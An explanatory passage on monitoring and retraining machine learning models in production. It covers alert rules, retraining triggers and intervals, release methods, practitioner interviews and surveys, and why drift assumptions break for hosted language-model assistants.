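Drift alarms can't be the only reason for collecting labels, because pure concept drift never sets one off. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies recommend watching for known causes of input drift and reconsidering at least once a year whether each model's performance needs checking, or more often if a failure would put patients at greater risk. A year is a long time between reviews for a fraud model, because fraudsters actively try to change which answers are right.

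### Which alarms should wake someone

Harm to users is the usual test for an urgent alarm in site reliability engineering, but late labels make harm hard to measure overnight. These rules allow for that:

- Measured accuracy should wake someone if it falls below a limit that the team set in advance, and if there are enough cases to rule out chance.
- An obvious fault should wake someone even without labels. Examples are ten minutes of identical predictions, a feature that is missing from most records, or amounts that are suddenly a hundred times too small. Real customers rarely change like that.
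- Even then, the alarm should go off at night only if waiting until morning would be expensive and the person on call can do something, such as restoring the previous version or sending decisions to human staff. Suppose a lender approves 600 orders of €80 overnight. If a fault raises the default rate from 4% to 6%, waiting costs about €960, and the problem can probably wait. If the rate rises to 30%, waiting costs about €12,500.
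- A fall in estimated accuracy, a change in predictions, or drift in a feature that the model relies on heavily should go to a queue for working hours. Someone should look for a cause and, if none turns up, collect labels.
- Drift in any other feature should appear on a chart but send no message. Engineers will want the chart when they are investigating something else.
- Several alarms from one data source should arrive as a single message. Huyen wants each message to describe the problem in detail and, where possible, to include instructions for dealing with it, since the person who receives it may never have worked on the model.
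- If nobody has acted on a particular alarm for several months, the team should raise its threshold, move it to the queue or delete it.

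## Deciding when to retrain and how to release the new model

When labelled cases have confirmed that a model has become less accurate, and engineers have ruled out a fault in the data, they usually retrain the model on newer examples. Many companies retrain every quarter, week or day without waiting for that evidence, because they assume their models will decay. Huyen observes that many of them choose the interval by gut feeling instead of by experiment. In a blog post on real-time machine learning, Huyen (2022) gives an example: "once a day seems about right".

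### Four triggers

A *retraining trigger* is the rule that starts a new training run. The table compares the four main kinds as they might apply to the pay-later model.

| Trigger | What it requires | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date, such as the first of each month | A scheduler | Runs that improve nothing | A sudden change has to wait for the next date |
| A volume of new data, such as 50,000 labelled orders | A count of new records | Runs that follow traffic, not need | A sale starts a run, but a real change in a quiet month doesn't |
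| A measured fall in accuracy, such as below 90% | Prompt labels, and enough of them | Labelling | Late labels delay the run, and small samples cause false alarms |
| A drift alarm | A reference window and a well-chosen threshold | Running the tests and handling false alarms | Harmless drift starts a run, but pure concept drift doesn't |

In *Lecture 6*, part of a course for practitioners, Tobin, Le and Rachakonda (2022) recommend starting with the simplest option, retraining by hand, and considering automation once a team retrains more than about once a month. The team should then use a fixed schedule, such as training every week on the previous month's data. They say that an accuracy trigger can react faster and waste fewer runs, but is harder to operate.

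Late labels limit all four triggers. Suppose shoppers have six weeks to pay, and their behaviour changes on 1 March. The company can't measure the full effect on accuracy until mid-April. A drift alarm might go off on 2 March, but a model retrained that day would have no labelled examples from after the change, so it would make the same mistakes as the old one. The alarm is more useful as a reason to collect labels quickly.

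A drift trigger can also start unnecessary retraining. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset while choosing data for an experiment. Of the 428 features, 190 had clearly shifted between the first and second halves of the data, but the model did not consistently get worse.

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) found that retraining only after a drift alarm usually used less energy than retraining on a schedule. On one Google dataset, however, retraining with two of the drift detectors used more, because running them took energy and they barely reduced the number of training runs.

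### Choosing the interval by experiment

Huyen suggests deciding how often to retrain by measuring how much fresh data improves a model, rather than by gut feeling. CodeCut's *Data Freshness Experiment* summarizes the procedure from her book. An engineer trains model A on data from January to May, model B on April to August and model C on July to November, then tests all three on December data. The windows are equally long, so the main difference between the models is the age of their data. If A does much worse than C, the company should consider updating its model more often.

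How often to retrain depends on the experiment's results and on what mistakes and retraining cost. Suppose the pay-later company finds that C gets 5.0% of December's decisions wrong, B 5.6% and A 6.2%. (All figures in this example are invented.) Their data ended zero, three and six months before December, respectively, so each month of age adds 0.2 percentage points. With 100,000 shoppers a month, that is 200 extra mistakes. If a mistake costs €10 on average, each month of age adds €2,000 to the monthly cost of mistakes. Retraining costs €9,000, mostly for staff to check the data and test the new model.

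If the company retrains every k months, the model's average age is k/2 months, so

monthly cost = 2,000 × k/2 + 9,000/k

| Retrain every | Extra mistakes, per month | Retraining, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | €1,000 | €9,000 | €10,000 |
| 3 months | €3,000 | €3,000 | €6,000 |
| 6 months | €6,000 | €1,500 | €7,500 |
| 12 months | €12,000 | €750 | €12,750 |

The cheapest interval is √(2 × 9,000 / 2,000), or three months. Retraining every two or four months would cost only €250 to €500 more per month, so a rough guess is good enough if it is close. Retraining every night, however, would cost about €270,000 a month. If automation cut the cost of a run to €100, the best interval would fall to about ten days.

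These figures don't include label delay. If labels take six weeks to arrive, each new model is trained on data that is already six weeks old. This adds €3,000 to the monthly cost in every row but doesn't change the best retraining interval.

Testing on December also makes it harder to tell whether recent data help. Model C was trained on sales from November and the start of the Christmas season, so it may do better because its data come from a similar time of year, not because they are recent. Repeating the test for several months would help separate the two effects. The last row of the table assumes that the model keeps getting worse at the same rate after six months, which nobody has tested.

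If A, B and C perform about equally well, the company can retrain less often and spend the money on better features or a different kind of model. If they differ greatly, the company may still be able to reduce the need for retraining. Huyen suggests using separate models for markets that change at different speeds, so that a house-price model for rural Arizona doesn't have to be retrained as often as one for San Francisco.

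Models decay at very different rates. Colyer (2018), in *Continuum*, describes an algorithm that ranked results using data from Twitter and became about 10% worse in an hour. By contrast, Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, found that retraining sales forecasting models less often kept their forecasts about as accurate and cost less. The study tested ten kinds of model on 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from other retailers, with schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none.

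This seems to conflict with Huyen's story of the grocery model, whose forecasts were hurting the company a year after launch. One possible explanation is that forecasting models usually take recent sales as input, so they can follow a rise or fall in demand without retraining. We don't know whether the grocery model used recent sales, or whether a data fault caused the problem.

### Recent tests of retraining rules

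Dasari's experiment is the most direct comparison of retraining triggers. It simulated streams of 10,000 records in which the right answers changed halfway through, either suddenly, gradually or back and forth. Each trigger could retrain the model 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready. Dasari also tested streams of 50,000 records built from network traffic and consumer loans, for 3,933 runs in total.

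When the model stayed fixed between retraining runs, retraining on a simple schedule gave higher accuracy than either reactive rule after sudden and gradual changes, by 8.6 to 16 percentage points on the simulated data and by up to 27 points on the network data. The reactive rules did better only when the change kept reversing. When the model was updated slightly after every record, no retraining rule made a practical difference.

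The two reactive rules failed in different ways. The first started a retraining run when the error rate over the last 200 records exceeded 27%, and it wasted most of its runs before anything had changed. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and chance typically moves the rate over 200 records by about 3 points, so about 14% of unchanged windows would exceed the threshold, and the rule checked after every record. A larger window or a higher threshold would have made it a stronger competitor. The second rule used ADWIN, a detector that compares the error rates in older and newer records. It missed gradual changes and left most of its runs unused when retraining was slow.

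Slow retraining also affected the schedule. Twenty runs in 10,000 records means one every 500 records. If each new model takes 520 records to train and release, every second run has to be skipped because the previous one is still in progress, so the company gets ten new models instead of twenty.

Dasari's results favour scheduled retraining, but under conditions that many companies don't have. Labels arrived immediately, and Dasari used a simple linear model and excluded datasets where the change did no measurable harm. Scheduled retraining would have had little or no benefit on the excluded fraud data.

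Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the price of retraining. They define

α = c / (e × N)

where c is the cost of retraining, e is the cost of a wrong prediction and N is the number of predictions in a period. In the pay-later example, α is 9,000 / (10 × 100,000), or 0.009. The total cost of a plan is α times the number of retraining runs, plus the model's error rate in each period.

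Their own method uses the record of past models to forecast how accurate the current model and a new one would be, then retrains if a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with retraining than without. Averaged over a range of values for α, it had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. The table shows the results for one of these datasets, where the task was to predict whether electricity prices would rise or fall. The last row shows the best possible retraining plan, which would require knowing the future.

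| Method | Runs when α = 0.9 | Total cost | Runs when α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN drift detector | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Forecasting method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The drift detector retrained once on average in both cases because it doesn't account for cost. That was too often when retraining was expensive and not often enough when it was cheap. Even the cheap case is expensive by the standards of the pay-later model, where an α of 0.1 would mean paying €100,000 per run. The forecasting method also needs a history of earlier models. Regol and colleagues started it with about seven periods of data, which a new product wouldn't have.

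Drift triggers do better in some settings. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that retraining after detected drift was about as accurate as retraining at every interval, and both were much more accurate on average than never retraining. Malware changes constantly because its creators want to avoid detection. A drift trigger saves money for malware detection only if it skips a good share of the scheduled retraining runs.

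### Starting again or continuing

Engineers can retrain a model from scratch, which Huyen calls *stateless* retraining, or continue training the existing one on new data, which she calls *stateful* training or fine-tuning. A company that trains from scratch every day on the last 90 days of data processes each day's records 90 times, rather than once as with stateful training. Huyen reports that the food delivery company Grubhub cut its training costs 45-fold by switching its daily retraining from stateless to stateful.

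The saving comes with a risk of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network abruptly loses what it learned earlier as it learns something new. A fraud model that trains only on this week's payments might stop recognizing a type of fraud that nobody has tried for a month. For this reason, Tobin and colleagues don't generally recommend continued training, and they say that a team using it needs thorough tests on every type of case that matters. Huyen is more in favor of it, but she acknowledges that many companies find the results inadequate and return to training from scratch. According to Huyen (2020), the companies that have had the most success with it also train a model offline in parallel and combine the two models.

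A new feature or a different model design normally requires retraining from scratch. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, says that standard versions of tree-based models such as random forests and XGBoost also require this, though some implementations can add new trees to an existing model.

A team that trains from scratch has to decide how far back its data should go, and the answer depends on the kind of drift. After covariate shift, old examples are still correct, so the team can keep them and give more weight to those that resemble current cases. Concept drift makes old examples wrong. If the price of Huyen's San Francisco apartment fell from $2,000,000 to $1,500,000 two months ago, a model that averages the past 12 months would value it at about $1,917,000, since ten months have the old price. Using only the last two months would give the right price, but with a sixth of the data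 and no information about other seasons.

Huyen describes two common choices of data for continued training, the data since the drift began or the data since the last update. For training from scratch, Raschka gives an example of a compromise that uses 30% of the original data and 70% recent data. A team can compare such options by running the freshness experiment with windows of different lengths instead of different ages.

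### When retraining is the wrong response

A model retrained on faulty data will learn the fault. In the mix-up of euros and cents, an €80 order reached the model as 80 instead of 8,000. A new model trained entirely on such records learns that 80 means an ordinary order, and accuracy recovers. When another team later fixes the bug, the same order arrives as 8,000 again, and the new model treats it as an €8,000 purchase. If the training window contains both kinds of record, the model can't learn a consistent meaning for either number. An automatic trigger makes training on faulty data more likely, because the fault can set off the drift alarm that starts retraining.

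Retraining can also strengthen a feedback loop. The pay-later company only learns whether the shoppers it approved have paid, so a model that wrongly refuses newcomers gets no new examples that would correct it, however often the company retrains. In *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, Yan describes a spam classifier for product reviews whose decisions become its next training labels. Yan recommends having people check 1% to 5% of the reviews, then correcting similar mistakes before training.

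For recommender systems, both Yan and Huyen suggest recording each item's position on the page. During training, the model can learn how many clicks an item got because it was at the top. For live predictions, engineers set the position to the same value for every item, so that earlier rankings have less influence. Huyen warns that this may not be enough.

Some disturbances end before retraining can help. Among these, Tobin and colleagues include attacks by malicious users and people who try a product briefly and leave. If a week-long sale attracts unusual shoppers and the company needs six weeks to get labels, the new model will arrive long after those shoppers have left, and its training data will include a week unlike the traffic it will serve. Retraining can help during a short event if feedback is fast. Huyen uses Black Friday to argue for updating shopping recommendations during the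 day, which is possible because clicks arrive within seconds.

### The risks of frequent updates

In her book, Huyen recommends that companies learn to retrain models quickly. She describes continual learning as "largely an infrastructural problem" in *Chapter 9. Continual Learning and Test in Production* (O'Reilly). Her plan has four stages: manual retraining, automated retraining, automated stateful training, and updates whenever the data shift and performance falls. She thinks a company that can do stateful training can easily change how often it retrains.

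Chen and colleagues are more cautious. In Chapter 10 of *Reliable Machine Learning*, "Continuous ML", they warn that continuous training exposes a system to changes that are "inherently unknowable in advance". A fixed model can become outdated, but engineers have tested the version that is running, whereas a model that updates itself can change in response to an event nobody thought to test for.

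Huyen also warns that more frequent updates give more opportunities for failure and make a model easier to manipulate, according to Jeon's summary of her chapter, *Chapter 9. Continual Learning and Test in Production*. Suppose 1% of updates contain a serious fault that the tests miss. A company that updates quarterly has about a 4% chance of releasing at least one faulty update in a year, compared with 41% for weekly updates and 97% for daily ones. Frequent updates may also replace a faulty model sooner, but not if the fault is in the data and each new model learns it again. The two books mostly differ in emphasis, and both conclude that faster training requires better automatic checks.

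### Releasing the new model

The first check is an *offline test*, in which engineers run the new model on past cases with known answers. Huyen points out that an old test set can't show whether a model has adapted to new conditions. Yan therefore holds back the most recent data, such as the last seven days, and trains on the rest. The new model has to beat a simple baseline, such as ranking products by yesterday's sales, or the program stops the release. Yan prefers a stale model to a faulty one. Tobin and colleagues also compare the old and new models on important groups of users and known edge cases.

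An offline test takes few resources and puts no users at risk, but it can miss faults that affect both the training and test data. If order totals have been wrong for a month, they are also wrong in the last seven days, and a model trained on them will pass. The test also can't show how people will respond to recommendations they have never seen. In Yan's procedure, the released model is not exactly the one that passed, because Yan retrains it after the test on all the data, including the seven days held back.

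In a *shadow deployment*, both models receive every live request, but users see only the old model's answers. This shows whether the new model is fast enough, whether it crashes, and whether live features differ from those in training. Engineers can also look for suspicious disagreements, such as a product that the old model ranked 10,000th and the new one ranks first. Jeon calls this the safest way to deploy a model but notes that it doubles the cost of making predictions. A shadow deployment can't show how users would react to the new model's choices, or whether shoppers approved only by the new pay-later model would have paid.

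A *canary release* sends a small share of real traffic to the new model, and engineers increase the share if nothing goes wrong. Its main purpose is to limit damage. If the new pay-later model refuses everyone, a 1% canary affects about 33 shoppers in a day instead of 3,300. But 33 decisions a day are far too few to show whether the error rate has risen from 5% to 6%, and the labels take weeks to arrive.

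An *A/B test* assigns users at random to the old or new model and continues until there are enough cases for a reliable comparison. It gives the best evidence of whether the new model improves results, but it can be slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5.6% to 5.0%, the pay-later company would need about 22,000 shoppers for each model. Getting that many would take around 13 days, and the last labels would arrive six weeks later. A company that retrains every three months could wait that long, but one that retrains every week would have released several newer models before getting the result.

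Huyen suggests *bandit* algorithms, which send more users to whichever model is doing better so far, as a faster option. She cites an experiment by Greg Rafferty of Google in which an A/B test needed over 630,000 samples and a bandit fewer than 12,000. This probably exaggerates the advantage, because with only two models, splitting users evenly is close to the fastest way to learn which is better. Most of the 50-fold difference likely comes from holding the bandit to a looser standard of proof. The clearer benefit is that fewer users get the worse model during the test. Bandits work best with quick feedback, which the pay-later company doesn't have.

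If a new model misbehaves despite these checks, engineers can *roll back* to an earlier version. Yan recommends keeping at least seven working versions if there is room, so that the team can restore service before looking for the cause. Rollback works only if the old version still accepts the current data format. Stateful training makes rollback harder because each version builds on the one before. If faulty data entered three updates ago, the team has to return to the version before that update and redo the updates from there without the bad records. Huyen therefore wants companies to record which model each version came from.

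Rollback can't reverse loan approvals or refusals that the bad model has already made. Those decisions also stay in the company's records, so engineers need to check them before the next training run.

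## How working engineers understand failure

The advice so far comes mostly from people who write books, lectures or software guides. A search found no study of whether it changes engineers' judgment. Such a study would have to compare engineers who have studied the advice with similar engineers who haven't, perhaps by asking both groups to diagnose the same incident. Existing interviews and surveys describe the profession but don't measure the books' effect.

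This is clearest for Huyen's book, which came out in May 2022. The best-known interviews took place during the 2021–22 academic year, and one of the larger surveys closed in April 2022. Few participants, if any, could have read the finished book, though some may have seen her lecture notes. Many had probably never taken a course on the subject either. *Teaching MLOps in Higher Education through Project-Based Learning*, a 2023 account of two university courses, notes that universities did not generally emphasize MLOps.

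### The Berkeley interviews

The most detailed evidence comes from *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), for which Shankar, Garcia and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 18 machine learning engineers who had worked on live models. Six worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, six at companies with 100 to 1,000, and six at larger ones. Their fields included self-driving vehicles, advertising, banking and cybersecurity.

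The researchers found the eighteen engineers through professional contacts and open calls on Discord, Slack and Twitter, and interviewed each by video for 45 to 75 minutes. They asked how the engineers experimented, tested models before release, monitored them and responded to faults. Two researchers read the transcripts independently, grouped similar passages by theme and compared their results. The team kept recruiting until further interviews stopped adding to the findings. Interviews with eighteen volunteers can reveal a wide range of practices but not how common each one is, and people who follow MLOps forums may be more careful than most engineers.

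Shankar and colleagues conclude that success depends on three things. *Velocity* is how fast a team can turn an idea into a trained model, ideally within a day. *Validation* means catching mistakes before users see them. *Versioning* means keeping several versions of models and data, so engineers can trace a bug or switch to a model that works. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a longer account of the same interviews, replaces validation with *visibility*, which means everyone with a stake in a model can see how its parts are performing.

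Working quickly can conflict with evaluating models consistently. At a retail company, every engineer working on one model had a private, slightly different copy of the evaluation code. This was quick, but the engineers applied different standards when deciding whether to release a new version, and the company eventually began to standardize the code.

Ten of the 18 engineers described adding live failures to their test data instead of relying on a fixed test set. At a small language-processing company, three people met weekly to review every failed prediction, and analysts then collected similar examples. One engineer contrasted this with academic research, where people usually test on data that never change.

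#### Retraining as a precaution

Engineers often retrained without waiting for evidence of decay. One at a cybersecurity company retrained every day so that the model was never more than a day out of date. Another, who worked on recommendations, started each run as soon as the last one finished, because a run took three or four hours. Others waited months. None reported a scientific method for choosing the interval, which fits Huyen's remark about gut feeling.

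Shankar and colleagues rank the engineers' data problems by how often they occurred, with late labels first, missing or corrupted data second, and slow, natural drift last. Seven engineers said that frequent retraining took care of natural drift. When asked for an example of a drift problem, one engineer couldn't think of a good one.

This is weaker evidence against drift than it sounds, because a team that retrains every day never sees how badly last year's model would perform. Four of those seven engineers also said their labels arrived late, including one at a small finance company who waited at least two weeks for feedback and said, "I have no idea how well [models] actually perform on live data." Retraining may have solved the problem, or the engineers may have had no good way to measure it.

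Retraining also doesn't update hand-written code. A cloud computing engineer described a feature that sorted numbers into bins. As the data changed, the bins stopped being useful and the predictions went wrong.

#### Fallback models and rules

When a model failed, engineers first tried to restore service, then looked for a proper fix, which could take a long time. Some switched to an older or simpler model. At an advertising company, a second model took over if the main one got worse, as long as the second was still performing within its limits.

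Other repairs did not change the model. One model kept missing the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. The engineer added a rule to catch similar spellings, because a new model would have required the team to relabel all the training data. Another team blocked a customer-support chatbot's suggested replies if they contained a time, because the chatbot might guess a company's opening hours.

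Engineers can add rules like these quickly but find them hard to remove. One engineer thought removing them was too risky even after the model had improved, because it might cause failures elsewhere. Shankar and colleagues describe how such repairs turn a system into a "pipeline jungle", a mix of models, rules and data-processing steps that is difficult to change even slightly.

#### Alerts that engineers learn to ignore

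Nine of the engineers described alerts on individual features and predictions. One ignored most alerts, estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and could recall only one in years that had justified getting up at night. Some of the alerts that could wait may still have pointed to real problems, so the 90% is not a false alarm rate. New staff at an advertising company panicked when they were first on call to respond to alerts, so they began by shadowing someone experienced.

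Part of the difficulty is setting thresholds. A cloud computing engineer said that software for measuring data was easy to build, but that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the rules that turn a measurement into an alert. None of the 18 engineers had found settings that caught real problems without many false alarms.

Experienced engineers preferred to look through the alerts themselves instead of silencing some of them. They knew the usual pattern, so they could learn something about the system even from false alarms. Huyen and Google advise sending fewer alerts, which seems safer for most teams because they lose this kind of knowledge when experienced engineers leave. Five engineers said that staff turnover made data checks hard to maintain, since a newcomer may not understand why a former colleague chose a particular limit.

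### Larger surveys

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries. They recruited 63 through social media, including LinkedIn messages, and 28 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. More than three-quarters lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States. Just over half had at most three years' experience with machine learning, and only 24% were machine learning engineers. The rest included software developers and project managers.

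Of the 91 participants, 77% monitored their live systems. Of all participants, 47% mainly used automated tools, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined methods. So about a quarter of those who monitored did it by hand. Experienced people seemed no more likely to automate than beginners. Some participants said they couldn't find suitable tools for generative AI or for their industry.

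Participants monitored model performance, drift, response time, computing resources, reliability, security, fairness and cost. They usually detected drift by comparing distributions, and often used simple thresholds for their two highest priorities, model performance and response time.

Seventy per cent of participants had encountered problems in live systems. The table shows how Naveed and colleagues classified the problems these participants described. The percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the problems, not of the participants.

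| Problem | Causes or examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poor model performance | Drift, badly formatted data, unusual cases | 38% |
| Slow responses | Complex models, too few servers | 25% |
| Infrastructure | Crashes, too little memory, faulty updates | 14% |
| Security and privacy | Leaked data, stolen models | 11% |
| Fairness | Unbalanced training data | 8% |
| Inconsistent or unreliable output | A language model that doesn't follow its instructions | 3% |
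| Accessibility | A product that doesn't work with assistive technology | 1% |

Slow responses and infrastructure together make up 39%, slightly more than the 38% for poor model performance. This is consistent with Google's review of its own pipeline, in which most failures had ordinary causes. The 38% also combines drift with several other causes, so the survey doesn't show how much of it is drift.

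About three-quarters of the people who monitored had run into problems, compared with roughly half of those who didn't. Monitoring may reveal problems, or people may start monitoring after something goes wrong, but monitoring is unlikely to cause the problems. Thirty-nine percent of participants took three days or longer to find and fix a problem.

The survey gives little detail about thresholds and alert fatigue. Only 34% of participants, about 31 people, described what made monitoring difficult. Naveed and colleagues classed 40% of the difficulties as extra work and cost, which includes alert fatigue from false alarms, and 31% as setup, which includes choosing thresholds. They don't give separate figures for alert fatigue or thresholds. One participant mentioned "noisy alerts" and the trouble of building dashboards that were useful without being overwhelming.

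Only 8% of the difficulties concerned poor or missing data, including missing ground truth, although late labels had been the most frequent data problem at Berkeley. The difference may come from who took part, since an engineer who has to score a model's predictions will notice missing true outcomes, but a project manager or software developer may not.

In *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024) analysed an earlier survey with 188 complete responses from 25 countries. A third of those who answered the question on monitoring said that less than 20% of the projects that reach production have monitored models, and only 19% said 80% or more. The published interval for the first figure, 32.8% to 33.3%, is much too narrow, because with 160 answers chance could move the figure by about 7 points either way. The result doesn't contradict the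 77% in the later survey, which includes people who monitor as few as one project in ten.

In the same survey, 71% said that their organization did not follow MLOps practices, such as automated retraining. Respondents said the main difficulties included building their own monitoring tools and choosing suitable metrics. Many teams therefore have no alerts and don't experience the alert fatigue that Huyen warns about.

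### The common picture of failure

These engineers work on very different products, but much of what they say describes failure in the same way. A model works well at launch and gradually gets worse because the data changes. Engineers can tell from a number, such as the model's accuracy, when it has become unacceptable. They then retrain the model on newer data or go back to an earlier version.

This account is an inference from separate answers in the published interviews, because no single engineer describes all of it. Daily retraining makes sense as protection against gradual decay. Four of the Berkeley engineers had formal targets, and Shankar and colleagues point out that a pipeline that misses its target, such as 95% accuracy for sorting images, is broken by definition. Participants in the 2025 survey reported retraining as a remedy for both drift and poor performance.

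*A Comprehensive Multi-Vocal Empirical Study of ML Cloud Service Misuses* (2025) lists 'ignoring monitoring for data drift' among the mistakes that developers make with cloud machine learning services. According to the entry, drift lowers accuracy over time, and developers who detect it early can retrain or adjust the model so that it keeps performing as expected.

The picture fits many real cases, including prices, fashions and fraud. It is also convenient, because an engineer can buy or write software for each step. Research on monitoring similarly offers more help with measuring drift than with finding causes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers, preprints and vendor websites. Nine described difficulty in measuring drift or distinguishing it from normal variation, and 18 offered a way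 to deal with that. Difficulty in tracing a problem to the part of the system that caused it appeared in 31 sources, but only a few offered help.

These counts partly reflect what researchers and vendors like to write about, so they aren't a ranking of engineers' problems. But they do suggest that getting a drift alarm is easier than finding its cause. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift.

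### Failures that don't fit

The same engineers describe many failures that were not gradual, had no agreed target or did not come from a change in the data.

#### Bugs in the pipeline

One Berkeley engineer forgot to remove apostrophes and other special characters from text. Another found that the value used to fill gaps in the data had become corrupted. Several accidentally swapped the labels of two categories. Most of the bugs were unlike any the other engineers mentioned, so a team couldn't simply write a test for each one in advance.

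The most worrying example comes from an engineer working on self-driving vehicles. Someone had reversed two variables in code that prepared extra training data. Accuracy in training was high, and in production the mistake would have lowered it only slightly. A colleague noticed it while reading the code, and the engineer could think of no other way anyone would have found it. A drift test on live data would not have caught the mistake, because the live data hadn't changed, and retraining would have run the same faulty code.

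Some engineers found bugs by comparing a model's accuracy in tests with its accuracy just after release. A large gap suggests a fault present from the start. Others broke down the results by customer or type of case to find where the mistakes were concentrated. Both methods need labels, so when labels were late, engineers checked the data or looked at individual examples instead.

#### Targets that are missing or keep changing

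For some models, nobody knows what to expect. An engineer at a company that makes website-building software had inherited old models with little documentation and said, "I don't have great expectations for what they should be doing." Accuracy on such a model might fall from 90% to 85% without anyone knowing whether 85% is acceptable.

Targets can also change while a model stays the same. An engineer working on recommendations tested a change that greatly improved what was then the company's main product metric. Partway through the test, the company began prioritizing a different metric, and the team abandoned the change.

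Sometimes the requirement was never clear. A cloud computing engineer reported that customers used the same word to mean different things, which complicated the release of a service to a new customer. Shankar and colleagues classify this as "unnatural data drift", but the customers could equally have disagreed about the word before anyone trained the model. Newer data would contain the same disagreement, so someone would have to talk to the customers.

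Responsibility can also be unclear, and a better drift test can't fix that. In the 2026 review, 30 of the 94 sources described problems with skills or organization, such as teams that didn't know who should investigate an alert.

#### People who notice first

While the chatbot's developers were releasing it to a small share of users, product staff would message them about strange replies and ask whether to add rules against them. Berkeley engineers on call opened tickets for user complaints as well as failed programs. Users can complain about problems that no metric covers, such as a reply that is accurate but rude.

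None of these researchers counted how often a complaint arrived before an alarm, so the interviews can't confirm Underwood's claim that many incidents are first noticed in public. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) has more direct evidence, from one live system built on a language model. The system's developers spent 30 minutes a week looking at it as a user would, with no coding allowed, and kept finding more failures than their automated checks did. But they had selected cases that their tests missed, which exaggerates the advantage of human observers.

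### What the books teach and what engineers do

The table compares some of the books' advice with what engineers report.

| Decision | Advice in the books | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| When to retrain | Measure how much newer data improves the model | Retrain at a convenient interval |
| What counts as failure | Set expectations, or start from what the product must do | Formal targets for some models, poor documentation for others |
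| Which alerts to send | Send few, with instructions for dealing with them | Many alerts or none |
| Where to look for a cause | Check for mistakes in the pipeline first | Search case by case, often without a fixed method |
| How to limit the damage | Roll back, or use guardrails planned in advance | Roll back, or add rules after a failure |

The books cover many failures that the common picture leaves out. Huyen discusses broken software, feedback loops and human error. Kästner tells designers to expect mistakes that nobody can explain. Most of the failures in the Berkeley interviews would not surprise a careful reader of either book.

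The opening stories are narrower than the chapters that follow. Huyen's grocery model and the recommendation model in *ML Operations* both worked well at first and then declined. A reader who remembers the stories better than the chapters could easily come away with the common picture of failure as decay, though this is only a guess. Engineers may have got that picture from vendors or from models that really did decay. The books may also have got it from engineers, since Huyen heard the grocery story from an executive.

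## Which assumptions fail for language models

The idea that failure is gradual decay comes from models that return a price, a score or a category, and that a company trained on its own records. A *large language model* returns text, and most companies that use one rent it from the company that trained it. Several assumptions behind a drift dashboard are therefore false for language models.

Suppose an online shoe shop adds an assistant to its website that answers 2,000 customers a day. (The shop and its figures are invented.) The shop is the *deployer*, the company that builds a product on a language model. The *provider* is the company that runs the model. When a customer asks whether she can return a pair of boots, four things happen:

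1. The shop's software searches its help pages for passages related to the question, a step that engineers call *retrieval*.
2. The software sends the model the shop's standing instructions, known as its *prompt*, together with the passages and the customer's message.
3. The model may ask to use a *tool*, a program that can look up an order or start a refund. The software runs the tool and sends back the result.
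4. The model writes a reply, which the software shows to the customer.

The shop's engineers could give this assistant the same dashboard as the pay-later model. That dashboard assumes that the model stays fixed, its outputs are numbers or categories, each case has a true answer, the training data can serve as a reference, and the model's owner can retrain it.

### A model that someone else can change

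Huyen's 2022 rule that prediction drift generally indicates a change in the inputs depends on the function from input to output staying the same. By that she meant that the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, don't change. A fixed function f always turns the same input X into the same prediction f(X), so apart from chance, the mix of predictions can change only if the mix of inputs does. The pay-later company can rely on the rule as long as it knows which version of its model is running.

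The shoe shop can't, because the provider has the weights. In an essay by six practitioners, Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024), in *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part II)*, warn that language models "can change without our knowledge". Huyen's condition about the weights is also too narrow for an assistant. A reply depends on the customer's message x, the shop's prompt s, the retrieved passages d, the tool results t and the weights w:

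reply = f(x, s, d, t, w)

Even if w stays the same, somebody at the shop can change s in a minute. Replies also usually depend partly on chance, so the same request can get two different replies on the same day. Yan and colleagues therefore recommend running each test input several times.

The table shows how this affects Huyen's rule. The share of conversations that the assistant hands over to staff, an output the shop can easily count, rises from 10% to 16%.

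| | Refund requests: share of all conversations | Refund requests handed over | Other questions handed over | All conversations handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| This week, if customers have changed | 44% | 30% | 5% | 16% |
| This week, if the model has changed | 20% | 60% | 5% | 16% |

If the model were fixed, the rise would mean that customers were sending different messages, but the provider of a hosted model may instead have released a version that is more cautious about refunds. Breaking the total down by topic separates the two explanations here, but it isn't proof, because refund requests can also become harder without becoming more common. To find out, an engineer would have to send the model the same requests as before and compare the replies.

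Many providers let deployers *pin* a version, which means requesting a specific set of weights by name. Yan and colleagues recommend doing this for the live product while running the newest version in a shadow deployment. With pinning, the assumption of a fixed model holds until the provider retires that version or the deployer wants a better one, and then the model changes all at once. Such a change can help one product and harm another. When the company Voiceflow moved from one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to a later one, its results on sorting customers' messages by intent dropped by 10%. At GoDaddy, the same later version narrowed the gap between GPT-3.5 and the more powerful GPT-4. Both were planned upgrades, so these cases are not evidence of how often providers change a model without notice.

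### Text instead of numbers

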